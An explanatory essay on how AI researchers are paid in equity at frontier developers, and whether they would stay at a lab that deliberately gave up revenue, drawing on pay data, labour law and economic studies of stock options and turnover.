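# Commercial success, equity value and where AI researchers choose to work

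## How AI researchers are paid, and the question at issue

A frontier developer, also called a leading lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for a small number of researchers, the scientists and engineers who design, train and improve the models. They pay researchers largely in equity, which is ownership in the company. Its value depends on how well investors expect the company to do, so a developer with fast-growing sales can offer more than one with flat sales, even if both pay the same salaries.

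This creates a difficulty for any developer that wants to give up revenue on purpose, whether by declining to sell to some customers, holding back a model it considers dangerous, or putting its researchers on work that earns less. Lower sales leave less money for compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models. Less obviously, the researchers might leave. Even if someone other than customers pays for the chips, nobody can guarantee that the researchers will stay.

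### What frontier researchers do

A language model begins as a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network predicts pieces of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. Researchers choose the data, the design of the network and the size of the adjustments, and work out how to divide the job among the chips. They try ideas on small models and judge which ones will still work at a much larger scale. Other researchers take the model through later stages of training, or test it for abilities and faults.

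Judgement about scale is hard to learn outside the few companies that can afford very large training runs. Some failures appear only in runs of that size, and the companies publish little about how they carry them out. A doctoral student can learn the mathematics at a university but cannot practise on a cluster large enough for such runs.

The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, reports how recruiters justify high pay: training a frontier model can easily cost more than $100 million, and one person who improves the training method may save tens of millions in compute. A run that collapses because the parameter shifts grow out of control, or because someone chose a bad setting, can waste tens of millions of yuan in electricity and hardware wear within days. On this account, employers bid according to what they would lose if a rival had the person, and they pay most for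 whichever job is the current bottleneck. These are a commentator's round numbers, not figures from a developer's accounts, but they explain why pay in the millions can look cheap to an employer.

The premium may not last. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that the labs hire from the same small pool, and that some researchers worry they will lose bargaining power as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI.

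### The parts of a pay package

An AI researcher's pay package has three main parts. Salary is a fixed amount of cash. A bonus is extra cash for signing or for results, and employees who leave early often have to repay a signing bonus. The rest is equity, which made up about two thirds of staff pay at OpenAI's UK arm in 2025, based on figures in BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*.

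Equity mostly takes the form of options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. A researcher with 10,000 options at $20 gains $300,000 if the shares reach $50, and nothing if they fall to $15. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a whole share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually staying for a stated time. Ten thousand units are worth $500,000 at a share price of $50 and still $150,000 at $15.

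Employees come to own a grant gradually, on a vesting schedule that often lasts about four years. If 40,000 units vest evenly over four years and a researcher resigns after 18 months, the researcher keeps 15,000 units and loses the other 25,000. As the grant vests, the researcher has less to lose by resigning, so employers add refresher grants of perhaps 10,000 more units each year, each with its own four-year schedule. Someone who receives them regularly always has unvested equity to lose, and the loss is larger when the share price is higher.

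A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives a closing price of $88.30 on 20 November and about 13.4 billion shares, for a valuation of roughly $1.18 trillion. The shares had opened at $111.50 two days earlier, so someone holding 10,000 shares since then had lost $232,000 on paper. A private company's share price is usually the one a few investors negotiated in its latest funding round. 宁 points out that salary arrives every month, whereas options get their first price from the next round's investors and become wealth only when an outsider pays money for them.

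Liquidity is the chance to make that sale. A researcher can own fully vested shares worth millions and have no lawful or practical way to sell them. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* reports that employees may also owe tax on equity before they can sell any of it. For instance, someone who uses an option to buy a $50 share for $20 may owe tax on the $30 difference without having received any cash.

One remedy is a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of a private company may sell shares at a set price. In February 2026 Anthropic was preparing one at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the same figure it was discussing with new investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The other remedy is a stock exchange listing. A listing normally brings a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares.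 MarketWatch found that Anthropic's staff, former staff and certain other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, and that the remaining locked-up shares are released in stages over the following year.

### The law on moving to a rival

Many employers outside California use non-compete clauses, which stop a departing employee from working for a competitor for some months. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, does not enforce them. Section 16600 of its business code (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024) voids contracts that restrain a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, with limited exceptions. Section 16600.5 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*) extends this to contracts signed elsewhere and makes it a civil violation to try to enforce them. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave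 for a rival without a waiting period. Researchers must still protect trade secrets, and Axios notes that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI drew confidential information from prospective hires.

Britain is stricter, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Some of its senior researchers face a full year of paid "garden leave", during which they may not join a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defends its terms as standard. An earlier British government proposed a three-month cap on non-competes in 2023 but never enacted it, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade published a paper with new options, including limits on length and outright bans. One option would ban non-competes only below a salary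 threshold, for which Global Workplace Insider (2025) gives a suggested level of £125,140. Frontier researchers would mostly earn too much to benefit, as staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost an average of £2.3m each in 2025 (Ingham, 2026). The competition regulator, the CMA, supports such a threshold, along with a legal limit on the length of non-competes for people above it.

The US competition regulator, the FTC, lists agreements between employers not to poach each other's employees among the practices that may bring criminal liability. A developer that gave up revenue therefore could not safely ask its rivals not to recruit its staff.

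### A developer with guaranteed compute

Suppose a parent company, a donor or a state guarantees a frontier developer's compute for years to come, and the developer then gives up a large part of its revenue. The question is whether its researchers would stay.

The guarantee removes the usual objection that a lab without sales cannot pay for chips and soon falls behind. It does not cover researchers' pay, which the three kinds of guarantor could help with to different degrees. A large listed parent can give researchers its own shares, which they can sell once vested and whose price may depend only slightly on the lab's sales. A donor can supply cash, but a lab that is a charity has no shares to give. A state can also supply cash, though voters might find the salaries hard to accept.

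Google DeepMind comes close to the first half of the experiment, since Google pays for its chips, but researchers still leave. Three current and two former employees told Fortune (2026) that people left because of cash-heavy offers from other companies, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed. Five accounts are too few to show how much each cause mattered, and Google has not given up revenue, which is the second half of the experiment. Still, the accounts make it hard to believe that secure compute is enough by itself. Fortune also found that some researchers thought the lab's focus on selling its Gemini models was crowding out open-ended science. For them, less commercial pressure might be a reason to stay.

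### Revenue, valuation and frontier position

Revenue is what customers pay a developer over a period. Valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Frontier position is how capable the developer's best models are compared with those of its rivals. The three usually rise and fall together, because better models bring in customers, revenue growth raises the valuation, and money from customers and investors pays for the chips and staff needed to build the next model.

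A company's share value and the quality of its models can move closely together, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that revenue growth slowed to about 45% over three months, after a stretch in which users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by a competing OpenAI model. The company's value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by only about 4% on the revenue news. Mowshowitz attributes the small drop to traders already knowing that the models had slipped. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic that autumn could have been reacting to the shares, the models or both, and an observer could not tell which from the resignation alone.

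Deliberate sacrifices can affect a developer's revenue, frontier position and valuation differently. A developer that finishes a model and declines to sell it loses revenue, but its researchers still work with that model every day. Its frontier position may even improve if chips that would have served customers go to research instead. A developer that moves researchers from its most capable models to less lucrative work may lose its frontier position while sales of existing products hold up for some time. In both cases, the effect on valuation depends on what investors expect. They can value a company highly when it has hardly any sales if they expect large sales later.

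A company's valuation depends on the profits investors expect it to earn in the future, so giving up profit once lowers it much less than doing so every year. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion in profit every year indefinitely and want a return of 10% a year. They will value it at $10 billion divided by 0.10, or $100 billion. If the company gives up a fifth of next year's profit, it loses $2 billion, which is worth about $1.8 billion today, and its valuation falls by less than 2%. If it gives up a fifth of its profit every year, the valuation falls by 20%. A researcher with $2 million in restricted stock units would lose about $36,000 in the first case and $400,000 in the second. These figures are only illustrative, because real developers grow quickly and unpredictably. Investors might also read one sacrifice as a sign of more to come, in which case a single decision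 could lower the valuation almost as much as a lasting policy.

Keeping present staff and recruiting new ones are separate problems too. Suppose a researcher received units when the shares stood at $10, the shares have since reached $50, and the developer then gives up revenue, which takes them down to $40. The researcher has lost a fifth of the grant's value but would still forfeit four times its original worth by resigning before it vests. A recruit has no unvested units in the company to forfeit. Companies often set a new grant as a sum of money and convert it into units at the current price, so an earlier fall in the price need not make the offer smaller. The recruit is concerned with how much the shares will grow from now on, compared with a rival's shares. A developer could therefore keep most of its staff for a year or two after giving up revenue, while the people it wanted to hire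 next went elsewhere.

### Three views of what holds researchers

One view is that researchers follow equity value and would gradually leave once they expected a rival's shares to grow faster. Another is that they want to work on the most capable models and would stay as long as the lab gave them the compute, colleagues and freedom to do so. A third is that they follow a developer's mission and would accept a loss of revenue if it served that mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), for example, commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

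## The view that researchers follow equity value

According to this view, when a developer's revenue grows faster than expected, investors raise their estimate of its future profits and pay more for its shares. Its researchers' existing equity grants become more valuable, so anyone who resigns before those grants vest gives up more. Recruits see how much earlier staff have gained, expect something similar, and accept offers they would have refused from a company with flat sales. The new researchers improve the models, which brings in more revenue.

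If a developer deliberately gave up revenue, its shares would fall or stop rising, so its staff would lose less by resigning and its recruits would ask for more pay.

After SpaceX listed at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, roughly 400 current and former employees had stakes worth more than $100 million each, according to Fortune (2026). The same article reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get through competitive hiring rounds. The head of a coaching firm, who has an interest in selling the service, says this makes sense if it adds $200,000 to a salary. However, the most sought-after researchers get offers without coaching. Employers' behaviour is better evidence that equity matters in recruiting. OpenAI began as a charity and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 partly so that it could give staff a financial stake.

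### What a pay package is worth

A researcher comparing two offers can estimate the value of each with a simple formula:

expected package = salary over the period + shares granted × expected price at sale × chance of being able to sell

The expected price is the average of the prices the researcher thinks possible, weighted by their likelihood. The chance of being able to sell is close to 1 for publicly traded shares once any lock-up has ended, and lower for shares in a private company. The formula ignores tax and risk. Most people would prefer a certain $2 million to shares that might be worth $4 million or nothing, so a cautious researcher would value the equity at less than the formula gives.

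Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $500,000 and has a grant that vests at 20,000 shares a year. The shares trade at $100 and the researcher can sell them freely. The table shows a year's pay at three share prices, and how many shares would be worth $2 million at each price.

| Share price | Value of 20,000 shares | Pay for the year | Shares worth $2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $2 million | $2.5 million | 20,000 |
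| $200 | $4 million | $4.5 million | 10,000 |
| $66.67 | $1.33 million | $1.83 million | 30,000 |

When the share price falls by a third, total pay falls by only about 27%, because the salary does not change. To restore the package, the company must grant 50% more shares, since each is worth two thirds of what it was. In general, if the price falls by a fraction f, the company must grant 1/(1 − f) times as many shares, so if the price halves, it must grant twice as many.

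The chance of selling matters as much as the price. If the company were private and the researcher saw only an 80% chance of ever selling the shares, the package at $100 a share would be worth $2.1 million. The private company's shares would need an expected price of $125 to match a listed rival's at $100. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made its grants more attractive even to a researcher who expected no further rise in the price.

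### Why recruits care about growth

The table describes someone who already holds a grant. A recruit usually receives a grant set in dollars, so growth matters more than the current price. A grant of D dollars at a current price of P buys D/P shares, which have an expected value of D × Q/P if the recruit expects to sell at a price of Q. For example, a $2 million grant buys 20,000 shares at $100 or 30,000 at $66.67. If the price then rises by 20%, the shares are worth $2.4 million in both cases.

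The timing of bad news affects recruiting. If a listed developer announces that it will stop selling to a large group of customers, and investors understand the cost immediately, the share price drops that day. Present staff lose money, but someone who joins the following month gets more shares for the same dollar grant and can expect them to grow in value as fast as other shares of similar risk. If the cost instead becomes clear slowly, over two years of disappointing results, each new recruit receives shares that are about to fall. A private company has a further problem because its official share price may date from a funding round before the announcement. Recruits would rightly think that price too high, and the company would have to use a lower one when converting their dollar grants into shares.

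A rival can still win recruits by persuading them that its shares will do better. If a recruit expects the rival's shares to double and the developer's to stay flat, the developer must offer $4 million in stock to match a $2 million grant from the rival.

Revenue is only a rough guide to which shares investors will favour. Figures from the research firm Sacra imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's was $10 billion, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Yet in early November OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), slightly more than the $1.18 trillion at which Anthropic's shares closed on 20 November. Investors were paying about $125 for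 each dollar of OpenAI's quarterly revenue and $69 for each dollar of Anthropic's. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's price was negotiated privately, while Anthropic's was set on a public market. Even so, a developer can evidently earn much less than its closest rival and be worth as much, provided investors expect it to catch up. That is harder to expect of a developer that has permanently given up revenue.

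### Making up the loss with shares or cash

A developer whose shares have fallen can grant more of them, but this dilutes its other shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company. Suppose the company in the example has 1 billion shares and employs 1,000 researchers on the same package. At $100 a share, it issues them 20 million new shares a year, and the original owners hold 92.6% of the company after four years. At $66.67, it issues 30 million a year, and they hold 89.3%. The extra grants reduce their stake by about 3.3 percentage points, on top of the one-third fall in the share price. Researchers who hold shares from earlier grants are diluted too.

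Alternatively, the company could pay each researcher the missing $667,000 a year in cash, for a total of $667 million. This would initially cost the owners the same as issuing the 10 million extra shares at the lower price. But the cash would come out of funds that could have bought chips, which is a serious objection for most developers, though a much weaker one if someone else has guaranteed the compute.

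A cautious researcher would prefer cash to shares with the same expected value, while one who believed AI companies were about to become far more valuable would prefer a rival's shares. Cash paid monthly also does not discourage researchers from leaving the next month, but the company can defer it, for instance by promising $2 million to anyone who is still there in three years. Such a promise encourages people to stay in the same way as unvested equity, and its value does not fall with sales as long as the company can pay. A developer that planned to give up revenue could make these promises beforehand.

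### Stock pay at OpenAI and Anthropic

Whether a developer could afford this depends on how much it pays in stock now. OpenAI's stock compensation, the cost it records for paying staff in equity, averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across roughly 4,000 people, according to Fortune (February 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The figure comes from financial projections shared with investors, according to Quartz. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that this average was about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before listing. It also reports that OpenAI's stock compensation equalled 46.2% of revenue, compared with 32.6% at Palantir, 14.6% at Alphabet and an average of about 6% across 18 technology companies.

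The projection looks about right against OpenAI's audited accounts, which show revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Four thousand people at $1.5 million each comes to $6 billion, or 46% of that revenue. The $6 billion is also a little over a third of the $17.2 billion in expenses that OpenAI incurred that year with Microsoft, its main supplier of computing.

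These costs have risen quickly. Muppidi's *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* reports that OpenAI told investors its stock compensation grew more than fivefold in 2024. BriefTea reports that the average cost of an employee at OpenAI's UK arm roughly doubled in 2025, from £1.1m the year before. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI employee stock pay hits record $1.5 million average* (2025), a short newsletter item, adds that OpenAI expected the annual cost to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030, which would bring it to around $21 billion. OpenAI was also removing its vesting cliff, the minimum time a new employee must stay before owning any of a grant. This makes an offer more attractive but lets a recruit leave after a few months with some shares.

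Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. This implies a staff of about 5,300, at an average cost of nearly $1.3 million a year. The stock component must be estimated from other figures. Sacra reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, but an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. The adjusted figure excludes stock compensation and non-cash charitable contributions, including about $2 billion for matching donations. The two results differ by $3.1 billion, so stock compensation was probably no more than about $1.1 billion.

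| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | about 4,000 | about 5,300 |
| Stock compensation | about $6 billion in the year | up to about $1.1 billion in the quarter |
| Per employee, at a yearly rate | $1.5 million | up to about $0.8 million |
| Share of revenue | 46% | up to about 6.5% |

Anthropic's figures probably understate what its staff receive. Accountants generally value a grant on the day the company makes it and spread the cost over the vesting period. Anthropic's valuation was about $350 billion in February 2026 and more than three times that in November, so shares granted early in the year came to be worth far more than the accounts record. Many private companies also make restricted stock units depend on a listing, and record no cost for them until the listing happens. If Anthropic did this, its third-quarter accounts leave those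 units out. The averages for both companies also include sales and office staff, and researchers' grants are presumably larger.

With those cautions, the amounts look small beside the companies' resources. OpenAI's $6 billion was about 0.7% of the $830 billion valuation that Fortune reported in February. Had the valuation fallen by a third, the same $6 billion of stock would have been 1.1% of the company, so keeping pay level would have cost other shareholders an extra 0.4% a year. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). If its stock compensation runs at $4.4 billion a year, replacing a third of it with cash would cost about $1.5 billion. Even if the true value of the shares were three times the recorded cost, replacing a third would cost under $5 billion. But Fried also reports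 $637 billion in computing commitments, and most of Anthropic's cash will have to go towards those unless someone else pays. If its compute were guaranteed, Anthropic could afford to make up a one-third fall in its share price for years, but it would find it much harder to match a rival whose shares recruits expected to double.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic had to publish before listing includes the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business. Mowshowitz gives one part of a close reading of the prospectus the heading "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People". Such warnings are weak evidence about how easily staff would leave, because companies list almost every imaginable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz calls most of the text in such filings boilerplate.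 The sums that developers spend on stock are more informative.

### Why companies give shares to so many employees

Economists have long found it odd that companies give stock to ordinary employees, who would usually prefer cash to a risky investment in their own employer. Motivating employees to work harder is a weak explanation, because each one receives so little of the value they create. A junior manager who creates $1 million of value for shareholders at a very large company might gain less than a dollar through stock options, according to Stanford GSB's (2001) account of work by the economist Paul Oyer. Larger grants do not change this much. A researcher who holds 20,000 of a company's 1 billion shares would gain $1,000 by saving it $50 million in compute.

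Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested this explanation against two others. The first, which they call sorting, is that options might attract people who are optimistic about the company and will therefore accept them instead of a larger amount of cash. The second is that options might help the company keep its existing employees. They took details of middle managers' pay from a survey of companies with broad option plans, assumed that each company had chosen its grants sensibly, and calculated what would have to be true for each explanation to work.

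The effort explanation for stock options was implausible because, at many firms, the extra pay employees would need to accept the risk was several orders of magnitude larger than what they would need for the extra work the options would bring. The sorting explanation required only that a somewhat cautious employee expect the shares to rise by about 25% a year. The retention explanation was plausible if market salaries for middle managers moved by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years, because companies may find options cheaper than constantly adjusting wages.

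Oyer and Schaefer also compared 798 listed companies. The 390 they classed as having broad option plans had an average of 970 employees, against 10,032 at the others. The companies with broad plans also had more volatile share prices, and 62% of them had positive cash flow, compared with 93% of the others. AI developers are now larger than the average company with a broad plan, but their valuations are also volatile, and OpenAI also has heavy losses. The study cannot establish that options kept employees from leaving, because it assumes that companies chose their pay plans sensibly. It also covers the late 1990s, when many employees considered it ordinary for share prices to rise 25% a year.

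The sorting result matters for a developer that gives up revenue. A researcher who expects the shares to rise by 25% a year for two years will value a $2 million grant at about $3.1 million, leaving aside risk and the wait, so the company can recruit that researcher at a discount. If researchers stop expecting that growth, the company loses the discount, even if its current share price has hardly moved. A stock market listing also reduces the discount, because optimists can then buy the shares without working for the company, though few could afford $2 million worth.

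Oyer (2004), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, modeled the retention explanation mathematically. The main assumptions are that renegotiating pay is costly and that employees' outside offers tend to improve when their own company is doing well. An employee stays only if the current package matches or beats the best outside offer. In a boom, rivals bid more, but the employee's shares have also risen, so the company matches the market without renegotiating. In a slump, the shares fall along with the outside offers, so the company avoids overpaying.

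This mechanism fails when one company's shares fall on their own. Suppose the researcher who earns $2.5 million at $100 a share could earn the same at a rival. If a general slump cuts the value of stock by a third everywhere, and rivals reduce their offers accordingly, both packages drop to $1.83 million and the researcher has no reason to move. If the stock falls by a third only at the researcher's employer, because it has given up revenue, its package drops to $1.83 million while the rival still offers $2.5 million. Writing for managers, Oyer recommends broad option grants to employers whose market value is related to their workers' market wages. A developer that gives up sales while its competitors keep growing no longer fits that description. If all the leading developers accepted the same limit on sales, their shares and offers might fall together, and the limit would do much less to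 encourage moves between them.

### Whether grants reduce turnover

The best evidence on whether employees respond to these incentives comes from Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*. They followed turnover at a large number of American workplaces before and after the companies granted large amounts of options to much of their workforce. Turnover fell by about half a percentage point a quarter, or two points a year, during the three years such options typically take to vest. At a typical company, with 20% annual turnover and half the workers receiving options, that amounts to a fall from 20% to 16% among recipients.

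Companies might make large grants just when staff are becoming happier for other reasons, so a fall in turnover alone would not show that the grants caused it. *The Option To Quit* therefore used changes in the options' value that nobody could have planned. It found that the options reduced turnover only where the stock market had done well since the grant, which is when unvested options are worth keeping. An earlier working-paper version found a larger effect at market leaders, including companies that investors valued highly compared with others in their industry. Both results suggest that staff respond to the value of what they would forfeit by leaving.

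But most of the effect was temporary. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to cancel 87% of the earlier reduction. With a reduction of two percentage points a year, the company avoids departures equal to 6% of its workforce over three years, then has additional departures equal to about 5% in the fourth. The authors conclude that options delay departures rather than prevent them. They add that a second grant can postpone the departures again, in which case their figure understates the rebound.

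Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, examined the timing more closely, using records of individual employees whose vesting dates were partly random. Soon after a vesting date, option holders quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher than they otherwise would have. Only voluntary departures increased, and the increase was larger when employees' unexercised options were worth more. On average, the options had delayed departures by three to five months.

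It is unclear how far these results apply to AI researchers. According to Oyer and Schaefer, workplaces that gave any options in 1999 granted an average of about $3,300 worth per employee. OpenAI's average in 2025 was about 450 times that. Larger grants should make people less likely to leave, but competing offers are larger too. If the pattern applies, a fall in the share price would mostly hasten departures that would have happened anyway. Delaying departures by a few months may help a developer a great deal during a training run, but much less if it is trying to keep a team together for a decade. Refresher grants may keep people for longer, but only while each new grant is valuable enough to wait for.

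### Vested shares

Employees who leave lose only their unvested equity. Suppose an early employee has $20 million in vested shares and $1 million still to vest. If the share price falls by a third, this person loses $7 million. Selling the vested shares beforehand would have avoided most of that loss, but resigning would not. After the fall, resigning would mean forfeiting about $670,000, which a rival can cover with a signing grant. The larger the vested fortune, the less the next grant matters, and someone with $20 million may feel free to retire, start a company or work for a charity. Even very large packages do not always keep people. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after one year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

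Vested shares give staff an interest in the company's commercial success. This includes employees who plan to donate their shares, since they can give more when the price is high. Researchers whose savings depend on the share price may therefore oppose a decision to give up revenue, even if they don't intend to resign over it.

At Anthropic they may also have some formal influence. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters and no financial rights. Mowshowitz interprets the company's rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body with the power to elect most of the company's directors. If he is right, employees with much of their wealth in the company's shares could help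 block the trust's directors from sacrificing revenue for safety.

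## The view that researchers follow the frontier

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, spent four or five years in high-frequency trading before joining OpenAI in 2018, when it was still a charity with no shares to give. He recalls in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that traders hid their discoveries even from colleagues. After several years, he says, everyone's algorithms were slightly faster, but he doubted that the world had changed much.

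Chen's choice is typical if researchers follow the frontier. On this view, they go where they can do the most advanced work, and revenue matters to them only because it usually pays for that work. Chen thinks a lab that wins at research will then find it easy to make money. If he is right about what drives researchers, a developer with guaranteed compute could give up sales and keep its staff, as long as its models remained among the best.

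### Compute and unreleased models

Most ideas for improving a model fail, and researchers usually have to train a model to find out which ones work. Someone with 1,000 chips can test ten ideas in the time that someone with 100 chips tests one. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* lists computing resources and data among the things that draw academics to leading AI companies, along with better pay and possibly stock. Some of these academics are on leave from their universities, so they can try the work without giving up a permanent post.

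A lab's total compute matters less to a researcher than the share available for their own project. OpenAI had about 500 people in research when Chen said that he and a colleague rank about 300 projects every month or two and allocate compute to make the priorities clear. Staff try to make "backroom deals" for more chips.

A lab could give each researcher more compute by giving up customers. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, uses 60,000 to serve customers and divides the other 40,000 among 500 researchers, or 80 each. If it gives up a third of its customers while a guarantor keeps paying for all the chips, it frees 20,000 of them, and each researcher now has 120. But the guarantee would have to grow for the lab to keep up with its rivals. If the lab started with the same amount of compute as its rivals, and they doubled theirs every year while its own stayed fixed, it would have an eighth as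 much as they did after three years.

Researchers at a frontier developer also work with models that nobody outside can use yet. Days after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Chen said that OpenAI already had models of that standard internally. Holding back a finished model would therefore give a developer's researchers exclusive access for longer, but that advantage would end once a rival released a better model that anyone could subscribe to.

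### Colleagues and influence

Researchers learn from the people around them, so strong colleagues attract others, and their departures can lead others to leave. Axios notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the employees who remain. Suppose that in a lab of 100 researchers, five will leave whatever happens, ten more will leave if they see five go, and another twenty will leave if they see fifteen go. The lab loses 35 people. If the ten would leave only after seeing six go, the lab would lose only the first five. Two labs whose staff feel almost the same about a decision could therefore lose very different numbers of people.

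Top researchers also told Axios that they care deeply about influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. As an example of this freedom, Chen cites OpenAI's early work on reasoning, or training a language model to work through a problem before it answers. He says this bet was unpopular at the time because existing training methods were still producing good results. He also says OpenAI uses more compute for exploratory research than for training the models it releases.

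Jerry Tworek, one of the researchers behind that work, gave a different impression. He joined OpenAI in 2019, worked on the project that became its o1 reasoning model, and announced his departure in January 2026, five weeks after Chen's interview came out. According to Core Memory's summary of *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), he left because he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk, pioneering work as OpenAI became more conservative, and he thought the other large AI companies had changed in the same way. Both men could be right, since a lab can spend most of its compute on exploration and still avoid the riskiest ideas. Tworek's case suggests that working at the frontier is not enough to keep every researcher, and that a developer under less commercial pressure might attract some of those who leave.

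Some kinds of influence depend on having customers. A researcher who wants to change how millions of people use AI needs a developer that has those users, though researchers can choose the next training method even at a lab that sells nothing.

### Reputation and being first

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer science researchers and found that they moved towards top technology firms in large numbers between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to these firms more strongly than a move to a university. Published work therefore seems to help researchers get industry jobs, but frontier developers publish little, and Google DeepMind has tightened its publication rules. Researchers at such labs have to rely more on the lab's name and the models it is known for, so having worked there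 becomes a weaker credential when those models fall behind.

Many people in the field also believe that their work could determine which company first develops transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. An executive recruiter told Axios that researchers' motives are partly money and "some ego about changing the world". For someone who wants to take part in that, a lab six months behind may be a poor choice even if its daily work is just as interesting. Researchers who expect a lab to be first will probably also expect its shares to gain the most, so a researcher who joins the apparent leader could be motivated by either the money or the chance to change the world.

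### Chen's account of why staff refused Meta

In 2025 Meta offered OpenAI's researchers very large pay packages. Chen says Meta approached half of his direct reports before it had hired anyone from OpenAI, and all of them declined. He says OpenAI does not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar and that people were happy to stay for several times less, which he takes as a sign that they "really believe in the upside". Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'*, interprets him as saying that they stay because they believe in OpenAI's direction and its chances of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

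"Upside" could also mean the value of the researchers' shares. A researcher who keeps $2 million a year in OpenAI stock and turns down $6 million in Meta stock doesn't expect to lose money if they think OpenAI's share price will triple and Meta's will stay flat. Their refusal is therefore not evidence that they prefer to work at the frontier.

Chen also said he had heard nobody claim that Meta would develop AGI first, even among people who had left for Meta. If he is right, some researchers knowingly moved to a lab they thought was less likely to develop AGI first. They may have gone for the money, or for more influence than they had at OpenAI, but a belief that Meta would be first cannot explain their choice. Roytburg's version of the quotation misses this implication because it refers to people who "have offers from Meta", who might not have moved.

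Chen's explanation of his staff's loyalty also served as a recruiting message, because he was trying to hire from Meta at the time and OpenAI benefits if candidates believe that its staff stay out of conviction. His count of refusals deserves more weight than his explanation, because the people involved could contradict it. But his direct reports are senior, so they probably have unusually large shareholdings and more say than most over the research. Chen himself said that OpenAI aimed to keep the key people and did not expect to keep everyone.

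### What scientists give up for better research conditions

Economists have tried to measure how much pay scientists will give up for work they prefer. Comparing pay across jobs is misleading because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a scientist turns down $110,000 from a company that forbids publishing and takes a $90,000 job that allows it. She gives up $20,000 a year for the freedom to publish. Comparing her with a less productive scientist who earns $80,000 in a job that forbids publishing would hide this loss, because she can publish and still earns more.

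Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, solved this problem by comparing different offers made to the same person. The data covered postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. In simplified form, the wage that scientist *i* is offered in job *j* is:

wage*ᵢⱼ* = ability*ᵢ* + b × science*ᵢⱼ* + other factors*ᵢⱼ*

Here "science" measures how much the job lets the person take part in open research, for example by publishing. Subtracting one offer from another made to the same scientist cancels out ability, so the remaining differences can be used to estimate b, the effect of science on pay. Stern found that b was negative, so jobs with more science paid less. A working-paper version put the discount at about 25%. The result held when only jobs outside universities were included, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person.

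The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay in exchange for openness, which frontier developers mostly do not offer. Applied directly, Stern's result implies that these developers have to pay researchers extra to accept secrecy. The frontier view is right only if AI researchers value compute and advanced models as the biologists valued publishing, enough to take less money for them.

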